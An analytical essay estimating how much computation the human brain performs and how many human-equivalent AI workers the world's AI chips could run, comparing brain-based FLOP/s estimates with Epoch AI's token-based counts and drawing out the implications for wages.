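Synapses change in strength as a person learns, which the calculation has so far left out. In the simplest models of learning, each change takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the compute by up to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, which again leaves the total within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

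Energy use gives some support for a small allowance for learning. Ordinary signalling between neurons accounts for more than half of the energy used by the outer layer of the brain, so learning must use less than half. If computation is roughly proportional to energy, learning less than doubles the total. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, and there are many more of these than synapses. Carlsmith calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, and he gives little evidence for his allowance.

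The brain also contains about as many glia as neurons. Some glia clearly process information, though biologists long thought they only supported neurons. In zebrafish, for instance, glia keep track of evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then make it change its behaviour. If each glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. According to one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so glia probably don't do most of the brain's computing.

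Neurons also release chemicals that spread slowly to whole groups of cells. These chemicals strongly affect behaviour, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Because the signals are infrequent, slow and shared by many cells, modelling them probably takes little compute.

Electrical synapses are harder to dismiss. They connect two neurons directly and continuously pass graded, analogue signals, so a model might have to update them every millisecond. If ordinary synapses need updating once a second, electrical ones would have to be about a thousand times rarer for them not to account for most of the computation. Carlsmith has no good count of them. He guesses that they add little, mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as unimportant, but he admits that this could reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of experimental tools.

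### Is a neuron the right thing to model?

Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip shows how badly the method can overestimate. Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

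Neurons could be the wrong level in the same way. The brain seems to use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity. One study found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons could be described with about ten variables. A computer doesn't need this redundancy, so it might do the same work by tracking just the ten variables. Carlsmith says that with more time he would have investigated this possibility first.

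These estimates could also be too low, because nobody has shown that any of these models is detailed enough. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was that researchers didn't know enough about how the worm's neurons worked, not that they lacked computing power.

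### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids the question of which biological details matter. It starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, measures what the machines need, and scales up. Its best-known version is by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, uses the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

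1. The retina sends signals to the brain along a million fibres, each of which reports edges and movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

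(An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.)

Moravec believed that AI needed hardware on this scale because most human thinking is unconscious. In an exchange with critics on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he argued that early AI researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to reproduce only the conscious part. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the rest of the brain are built differently. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives only 10¹² to 10¹³ operations per second. Scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

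The estimate for the retina itself is certainly incomplete. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to a huge range of light levels, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have recently trained neural networks to predict the signals that individual retinal cells send to the brain. Based on two of these networks, Carlsmith estimates that the whole retina would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

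These networks probably use far more computation than the retina's task requires. One of them takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. A good image classifier from the same period could identify objects in much larger colour images, ten times a second, using half as many FLOP/s. Researchers designed the networks to make accurate predictions and had no particular reason to keep them small. Carlsmith counts the results as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

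The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably learns less, and signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while much of the brain has many feedback loops. Moravec, by contrast, thought the retina probably did more computing for its size than average brain tissue, because evolution had refined it so thoroughly.

### Scaling up from image recognition

Networks that classify images offer another starting point, because they do something like what the visual cortex does, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2 as an example. For 95% of images, its top five categories out of 1,000 include the right one, which is roughly how well a person does. It takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second.

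Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing what share of the brain does the same job. If the share were a thousandth, the whole brain would perform 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it were a millionth, 10¹⁶. There is no good way to choose between such figures. In one study of 307 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, the image on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in spiking for only about half of them. The rest of the activity must have had other causes, and studies in mice have found that the visual cortex also responds to the animal's own movements.

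It also isn't clear that the networks had matched people at the task. People can recognize many more than 1,000 kinds of object, and the accuracy of networks like these fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on a set of photographs designed to be less predictable. Carlsmith considers the comparison weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't much too low.

The technology writer Eric Drexler compared several AI systems, including ones for speech recognition and translation, with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded, more confidently, that computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such estimates by a group that studies the future of AI, quotes this conclusion. Each comparison depends on the same kind of guess about how much of the brain the task uses.

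### How much computing could 20 watts pay for?

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

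Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, using a minimum energy of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than half of what the formula gives. Correcting this makes little difference to an estimate this rough.

Converting erased bits to FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer would need no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That seems generous, since ordinary computers erase many bits in each FLOP. But Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that erase nothing, and some physical processes that use very little energy take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this limit, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it wouldn't.

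The brain probably operates far below the ceiling. A 1998 study estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum for the information they handle. If that held for the whole brain, it would process very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second.

### Comparing signal traffic

AI Impacts (2015) estimated how fast the brain moves information around. Computer scientists measure this in a machine by counting how many links in a large network it can follow per second. AI Impacts treated a spike crossing a synapse as equivalent to following one link, and estimated that this happens in the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second.

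The computers in its small sample followed about 1.7 billion links a second for every 10¹² FLOP/s they could perform. A computer with the brain's communication capacity would therefore have about 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. (Carlsmith gives the top of the range as 3 × 10¹⁷.)

This estimate shares most of its inputs with the mechanistic method, so it adds little independent support for the upper part of the mechanistic range. Its figure for the brain's traffic comes from multiplying 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which are close to the numbers Carlsmith uses. The results differ because the sample of computers implies nearly 600 FLOP for each spike, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. That ratio may depend more on computers, which are much better at arithmetic than at moving data, than on what the brain's signals require. Carlsmith didn't vet estimates of this kind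 and gives them little attention, and AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated the brain's FLOP/s in detail.

### The cost of emulating a brain

Much higher figures come from work on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail for the copy to behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated the computing power this would take at different levels of detail:

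| What the emulation models | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² |
| The chemicals involved in metabolism as well | 10²⁵ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network, at 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the metabolic model, at 10²⁵. People who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

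Even the 10¹⁸ estimate is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although both are for neurons exchanging spikes. Most of the gap comes from the higher estimate updating every synapse 1,000 times a second instead of only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith also thinks the 10¹⁸ figure is inconsistent with the rest of the table, because updating 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update would take 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

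The estimates at the higher levels are for emulating a brain, which means copying its mechanisms because nobody knows which of them can be left out. An AI system that writes software or reviews papers doesn't have to copy any of them. So a figure like 10²⁵ FLOP/s is a poor estimate of the computing power an AI worker needs, unless the brain's abilities depend on its chemistry in ways that no simpler program could reproduce.

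### How much to trust the range

Many older estimates, by writers including Ray Kurzweil and Max Tegmark, also fall between about 10¹² and 10¹⁷. They agree because nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. If that method is wrong, so are all the estimates that rely on it, so having many of them adds little to the case for the method.

Carlsmith's main range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is best read as covering amounts of computing power that would plausibly be enough to match the brain. He finds the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. For one type of brain model, his best guess at the median is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the 16-bit peak of a single H100. Any count of workers based on the full range could vary by a factor of 10,000.

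## Does a chip that matches the brain's FLOP/s amount to one worker?

If an AI worker needs as many FLOP/s as a human brain, dividing the chips' total FLOP/s by the brain's gives the number of workers. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is about the 16-bit peak of one H100, so the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million workers. The same chips could run 2 billion workers at the low end of his range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, and 200,000 at the high end, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

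These counts assume that every chip sold runs AI workers at its peak speed. A more realistic count might start with the 7 million H100e used to run models, the middle of the rough range for the end of 2025. If each delivers 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply, matching one brain takes about four H100s, and the total falls by a factor of 12.

| FLOP/s per worker | 20 million H100e at 16-bit peak | 7 million H100e at realistic speed |
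| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 2 billion | 170 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 20 million | 1.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 200,000 | 17,000 |

These are counts of brains running at the same time. An AI worker can run all week, so 1.7 million of them would work as many hours as about 7 million full-time employees.

Epoch AI made the same calculation for OpenAI alone. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would run about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's preferred estimate, based on counting text, is 7 million. The article calls the brain-based count 500 times smaller, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 70. Some of the gap arises because the brain-based workers think 24 hours a day, while the others work eight. If both worked eight-hour days, the brain-based count would be about 350,000, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

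### What the division assumes

The division assumes that the AI's software gets as much done per operation as the brain does. If the software needed ten times as many operations for the same work, the number of workers would fall to a tenth, and it would rise in proportion if the software needed fewer operations than the brain.

Comparing FLOP/s also ignores memory, which a computer can run out of first. Storing 10¹⁴ synapse strengths at 5 bits each takes about 60 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain's synapses would fill nearly 800 of them, and 20 million H100s could hold the synapses of only about 25,000 brains. An AI worker wouldn't have to store a number for every synapse, but it wouldn't have to reproduce the brain's arithmetic either, so the same objection applies to the FLOP/s comparison.

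Finally, dividing by the brain's FLOP/s allots a whole brain's computation to every job. The brain of someone who processes insurance claims also handles vision, balance and childhood memories, and the brain figure includes the computation for all of this. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Software that processes claims could leave out much of what those neurons do.

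### The case for using the brain anyway

One advantage of the brain figure over measurements of current models is that it covers every cognitive task people can do. The computation needed to run GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, applies only to work that GPT-5 can do, and is of little use for estimating what a future system that could do the rest would need. Researchers can use the brain figure as a starting point before such a system exists.

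Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on this idea in 2020. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she treats the brain as a proof of concept that a certain amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, describes the method on his blog Cold Takes as estimating how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do.

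Cotra measures the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read about 3 to 4 words a second, so a model that ran on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would use about as much computation per subjective second as a person. This model would be one instance but 1,000 human-speed equivalents. Dividing the available FLOP/s by the brain's FLOP/s gives the number of human-speed equivalents.

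She starts from the biological figure, then adjusts it because AI software might be more or less efficient than the brain. She bases the adjustment on evidence from current machine learning and her own judgement. One reason to adjust the figure upwards is that the things people build are generally less efficient than their counterparts in nature.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends Cotra's framework to estimate how quickly AI would go from having a large effect on the economy to matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By default, he assumes that training such a system would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, about 10¹³ times the compute needed to run it for a working year of 250 eight-hour days. Running it would therefore take about 10²³ FLOP per working year, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s during working hours.

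This is 14 times Carlsmith's central figure. It would reduce the estimate of 20 million workers at peak speed to 1.4 million, and the realistic estimate of 1.7 million to about 120,000. So even people who use the brain as a guide don't necessarily expect one brain's worth of FLOP/s to be enough for one worker.

### Do brains and computers use computation too differently?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with Moravec and other forecasters. The conversation is about when AGI will arrive, but his objection applies equally to counting workers.

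Yudkowsky objects that "the resource gets consumed differently". The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI needs 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing FLOP/s seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how brains use computation, or how the first AGI will.

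The number of workers depends heavily on which resource we use to compare chips with brains. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1,453 watts, enough to power about 73 brains. Twenty million H100s would therefore make about 1.5 billion workers by power, but 20 million by FLOP/s and 25,000 by the memory needed for synapses. Anyone who counts by FLOP/s has to explain why it is a better guide than power or memory.

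Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind as powerful as a person's using fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use. A typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most, so anything the brain does in about a second can take no more than about 100 successive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do 1,000 parallel operations one at a time, but a parallel machine generally can't do 1,000 successive steps at once, because each may depend on the one before. Some tasks should therefore take far fewer operations on a chip. Chips are also precise, while synapses are noisy, and it is easier to imitate a noisy calculation with a precise machine than the other way round.

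He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit. That is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste a lot of energy on each operation and still need every operation it performs.

None of this establishes how much computation the first AGI will need. Yudkowsky says it could need more than a brain or less, and that the better its designers understand intelligence, the less it will need. The brain is one data point, produced by evolution, which works very differently from human engineering.

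In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec replies that his estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, but surely not by more than a thousand, and that even a thousandfold error amounts to only ten years of improvement in computers. This is a reasonable defence of a forecast of a date, but it doesn't help much with counting workers, where a thousandfold error is the difference between 20,000 and 20 million.

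The imaginary Moravec also argues that evolution had no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain shouldn't find it too hard to get similar results. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but they couldn't run any human-equivalent workers because nobody had the software.

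Cotra's approach is less prone to this failure because she also estimates the computation needed to train the software. Carlsmith similarly says that brain estimates play a different role in Cotra's work than in Moravec's forecasts. Epoch AI's summary describes the path she studied, training one enormous model, as an unusually brute-force route to AI. The date when that training becomes affordable is therefore best read as a soft upper limit on when AI arrives, since a cleverer method could get there sooner.

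Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports on a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software). Their mistake was about how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve, so it doesn't show whether a brain's worth of FLOP/s is the right amount for one worker.

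Yudkowsky's objection is strong against treating 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the compute we should expect a worker to need. It is much weaker against Carlsmith's use of the figure as an amount that should eventually be enough, and Yudkowsky's own arguments suggest that good software could need less. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, dividing the chips' total FLOP/s by it gives a rough minimum for the number of workers they could run once the software is good enough. We can't tell from the brain alone when the software will reach that point.

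### GPT-5 uses far less than a brain

We can also test the division on a real model. Epoch AI puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, running GPT-5 at that pace takes between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than 10¹⁵ and below even the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Using Cotra's reading speed of 3 to 4 words a second would nearly halve the compute needed.

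One explanation is that GPT-5 does far less than a brain. The brain figure includes perception, movement and continual learning, while GPT-5's weights stay fixed as it works. A GPT-5 token may also accomplish less than a token of human thought. On one set of software tasks, Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Spread over that hour, this comes to between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which shrinks the gap to between 6 and 360 times.

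The other explanation is that the brain figure greatly overstates what office work needs. As an extreme example, early neural networks read printed characters with no more than about a million FLOP each. Reading 20 characters a second therefore takes about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, 50 million times less than the brain figure of 10¹⁵. A clerk who copies out documents has a whole brain, but the task doesn't need all of it.

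Character recognition was one of the first tasks to be automated, though, probably because it took so little compute. The tasks that AI still can't do may need much more. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the balance between them depends on the job. If a model can already do a job, the compute it uses is much better evidence of what the job requires than the brain is, but for other jobs the brain is still one of the few guides available.

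### A running cost for each task

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, varies the computation needed per worker by task. It orders all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computation allocated to it divided by the computation needed to do one person's work on that task.

The estimate for the easiest tasks is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, based on character recognition. (This is a yearly total, unrelated to the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.) For the hardest tasks, Epoch AI starts with Carlsmith's figure of about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. It raises this by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient, and settles on 10²⁴. Between these estimates, the compute required rises by the same factor with each step along the scale.

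*GATE* assumes that about 10²⁸ FLOP a year was available to run AI at the start of 2025. If all of it went to a single task, the number of workers would be:

| Task | FLOP per worker per year | Equivalent FLOP/s | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10 trillion |
| Halfway along the scale | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹² | 300 million |
| Hardest | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |

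These figures are what the hardware would allow. In 2025 nobody had software that could do the hardest tasks, however much compute it used, and *GATE* assumes that only about 10% of tasks could be automated at the start of that year. Running GPT-5 at human pace would take about as much compute as a task slightly more than halfway along the scale, but this doesn't show whether GPT-5 could do that task.

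The computation needed to do a task also depends on how much computation went into training the model. A model with too little training for a task can sometimes make up for it by using more computation when it runs, for instance by working through a problem at greater length. *GATE* assumes by default that a model trained with a tenth of the ideal amount needs 100 times as much computation to do the task. This multiplier can go up to 100,000, which lets a model do tasks that would ideally need about 300 times its training. *GATE* assumes the model can't do tasks that would need more training than that.

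The penalty matters a lot for the first AI systems that can do the hardest work. With the maximum penalty, one worker on the hardest task would need about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 3 million H100s at their 16-bit peak. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 would run about six workers. As developers trained larger models, the same chips could run up to 100,000 times as many workers.

The scale is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction at each end, and the smooth rise in compute between the ends is assumed for convenience. The top of the scale is also subject to all the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. Still, giving each task its own compute requirement fits what we know about character recognition and GPT-5 much better than assuming every task needs as much compute as a whole brain.

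### What a brain's worth of computing does to wages

Economists have used the same comparison to ask what people would earn if AI could do every job. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo supposes that each kind of work can be done either by a person or by some finite amount of computing power. A firm wouldn't pay a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing, so that cost sets a ceiling on wages:

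maximum wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

The wage ceiling applies even to jobs that people keep. In Restrepo's model, some work that isn't essential to growth may never be automated, because people do it too cheaply to be worth replacing. If their wages rose above the ceiling, firms would automate the work.

The ceiling depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person, which Restrepo estimates from the brain. He gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one passage and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in another, higher than most of Carlsmith's range. *GATE* prices an H100 at $40,000 and assumes that about 30% of chips wear out each year, so the hardware costs about $12,000 a year. If one H100 at peak speed could replace a worker, the ceiling would be around $12,000 before electricity and other costs, and lower still if the chip replaced several people working in shifts.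 If replacing a worker took 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the ceiling would be $12 million, which would affect almost nobody.

Those sums use the purchase price of chips. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing is what it could earn in its best use, which could be much higher while chips are scarce. He also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. But wages would stop growing with the economy. As computing power kept increasing, labour's share of income would fall towards zero, with the rest going to the owners of computing power.

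This conclusion holds for any finite amount of computing power needed to replace a person, as long as the total supply keeps growing without limit. The brain estimate mainly affects how long it takes. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 180 times the 16-bit peak of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the chip stock grew 2.5× a year, it would reach that level in about six years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per person, it would take about 13 years, if chipmakers could keep up that pace for that long.

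## How many workers does counting tokens give?

Counting the text that AI models produce gives many more workers than dividing the chips' FLOP/s by the brain's. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. They divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day, which is harder to estimate.

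### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI starts with all the computing power OpenAI used, which it puts at 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power for inference (44% of the total) | 480,000 H100e |
| FLOP in a day at 8-bit peak speed | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| FLOP in a day at 5% to 30% utilization | 4 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
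| Epoch AI's round figure | 10²⁵ |
| FLOP per GPT-5 token | 100 to 600 billion |
| Tokens a day | 17 to 100 trillion |

Epoch AI rounds the last line to "around 10 to 100 trillion". It also assumes that newer chips such as the GB200 run models with 4-bit numbers, which makes them faster than their 8-bit peak suggests.

As a cross-check, Epoch AI estimates the number of tokens from ChatGPT usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and at that rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. If the average message is 4,000 tokens long, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI adds another 25% for other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models through its API, which brings the total to 20 trillion.

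The message length is the least reliable number here. Four thousand tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than most chat replies, so the figure presumably includes GPT-5's reasoning as well as its reply. If the true average were 1,000 tokens, the total would be 5 trillion.

Epoch AI combines the two methods and gets a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. At 10²⁵ FLOP a day, that is about 530 billion FLOP per token, close to the top of the range for GPT-5. If GPT-5 uses less than that, OpenAI's chips could have produced more text than its users requested. The number of workers OpenAI *could* deploy depends more on what its chips can produce than on what users requested, although usage is easier to estimate.

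Epoch AI also compares its median with the number of tokens Google's models process, which was reportedly 980 trillion in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI says 35 trillion). This is only a loose check, because "processed" may include text the models read as well as text they wrote.

A count based on chat messages would probably miss more of the total today. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's average employee used less than 10% of their tokens on Codex, its coding agent, through August 2025. Every department has since made Codex its main AI tool. OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, but an agent can work through many steps in response to one request, so the number of messages is becoming a less reliable guide to the number of tokens.

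### Two ways to measure a working day

The simplest way to convert tokens into workers is to divide by the number of tokens a person thinks in a day. Epoch AI assumes people think at 380 words a minute, or about 507 tokens, which is roughly 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Epoch AI considered counting only spoken or written words, but rejected this because people think much more than they speak or write.

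The 80 million figure is based on the assumption that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid this assumption, Epoch AI used measurements from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models do long tasks. METR times skilled people on software tasks, such as finding a bug in a program, and gives the same tasks to AI models. On these tasks, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Eight hours of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would be enough to do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

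By this measure, GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinks in the same hour. In the terms of *Counting AGIs*, its capabilities per token are between about 0.03 and 0.3. The ratio varies widely between kinds of work. For translation, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would think, and a count based on translation would exceed 80 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined median of 7 million is close to 7.6 million, the geometric mean of the METR range alone (2.4 million to 24 million). The thought-based figure therefore seems to have had little effect on the median, though it helps explain why the interval extends so high. Weighting the two approaches equally on a logarithmic scale would have given about 25 million.

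This may also explain why Epoch AI's article says the brain-based count is 500 times smaller than its own, when it is actually 70 times smaller. With the thought-based count of 80 million, the factor would be 800. A factor of 500 would fit a count of about 50 million, and the article's subtitle says that OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of workers. The factor of 500 and the subtitle's wording may both be left over from a draft with a higher median.

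### Checking the result against prices

Seven million workers on 480,000 H100e is about 15 workers per H100e, each working eight hours a day, so an hour of human work takes about 0.2 hours on an H100. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated 0.5 hours from API prices. Models in METR's study used about $80 of API calls to do roughly 13 hours of human work. That is about $6 per hour of human work, about half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour at the time.

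The two results differ by a factor of only about 2.5, which is closer than we would expect given each method's assumptions. They aren't fully independent, since both rely on METR's tasks. The price-based figure also depends on the rental price we use. If an H100 cost half as much to rent, $6 would pay for a whole hour and the number of workers would halve.

If an hour of human work takes 0.5 H100e-hours, the 4 million H100e that Nvidia had installed by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people working around the clock, or about 34 million full-time employees. caseymilkweed compares the 8 million with about 1 billion knowledge workers worldwide and concludes that AI could have added only about 1% to that workforce, even if it had been able to do all of its tasks.

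Epoch AI's ratio of 15 workers per H100e gives about 13 million workers for the 870,000 H100e that OpenAI probably had for inference in December 2025. It gives about 100 million for the 7 million H100e that may have been running models worldwide, with an interval from 6 million to more than 4 billion. The worldwide calculation assumes that every chip runs something like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI does.

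Token counts also give the cost of the work. Epoch AI estimates that an hour-long debugging task costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The GPT-5 figures come from multiplying 100,000 to 1 million tokens by a price of $10 per million output tokens. METR similarly found that more than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what it would cost to pay an engineer $143.61 an hour for the same work. METR's comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs.

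Epoch AI's price covers only the text the model writes, and an agent reads much more than it writes. In an average eight-hour run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000. Each run cost about $123, or $15 an hour, which is above Epoch AI's range even though the agents wrote only about 62,000 tokens an hour. Human experts cost $1,855 on average. Keeping already-read text in memory would have made the agents cheaper. An eight-hour run isn't necessarily worth eight hours of an expert's work, so these figures don't convert directly into a number of workers.

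The digital employee in the 01.me estimate produces 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 360,000 an hour. That rate fits METR's range and is about what GPT-5 uses for an hour of human software work. The post's estimate of 6.8 million such employees therefore makes more sense as the number of people whose work AI could do than as the number whose thinking it could match.

Nobody has measured the tokens needed for most jobs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the same gap in its estimate of how much electricity AI workers would use. It describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as a "less measured variable".

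### How fast do people think?

Epoch AI's 380 words a minute is one of several speeds that researchers have used. *Counting AGIs* gives an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. Tom Davidson used 10 tokens a second, or 450 words a minute, as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, thinks and says. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed 100 tokens a minute, or 75 words, which is half the speed of ordinary speech. He called it a rough estimate based on what an internal monologue feels like.

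*The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990) gives a much higher figure of more than 4,000 words a minute. Korba had people solve verbal problems silently while he recorded the activity of their speech muscles. Afterwards they reported the clipped phrases that had gone through their heads, then expanded them into a full account of how they had solved each problem. The figure is how fast they would have had to speak to say the full account aloud in the time they took to solve the problem.

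| Assumed speed | Words a minute | Tokens in 8 hours | Workers, at 19 trillion tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | 75 | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Average reading speed | 238 | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Epoch AI | 380 | 243,000 | 80 million |
| Davidson | 450 | 288,000 | 66 million |
| Korba, full account | 4,000 | 2.6 million | 7 million |

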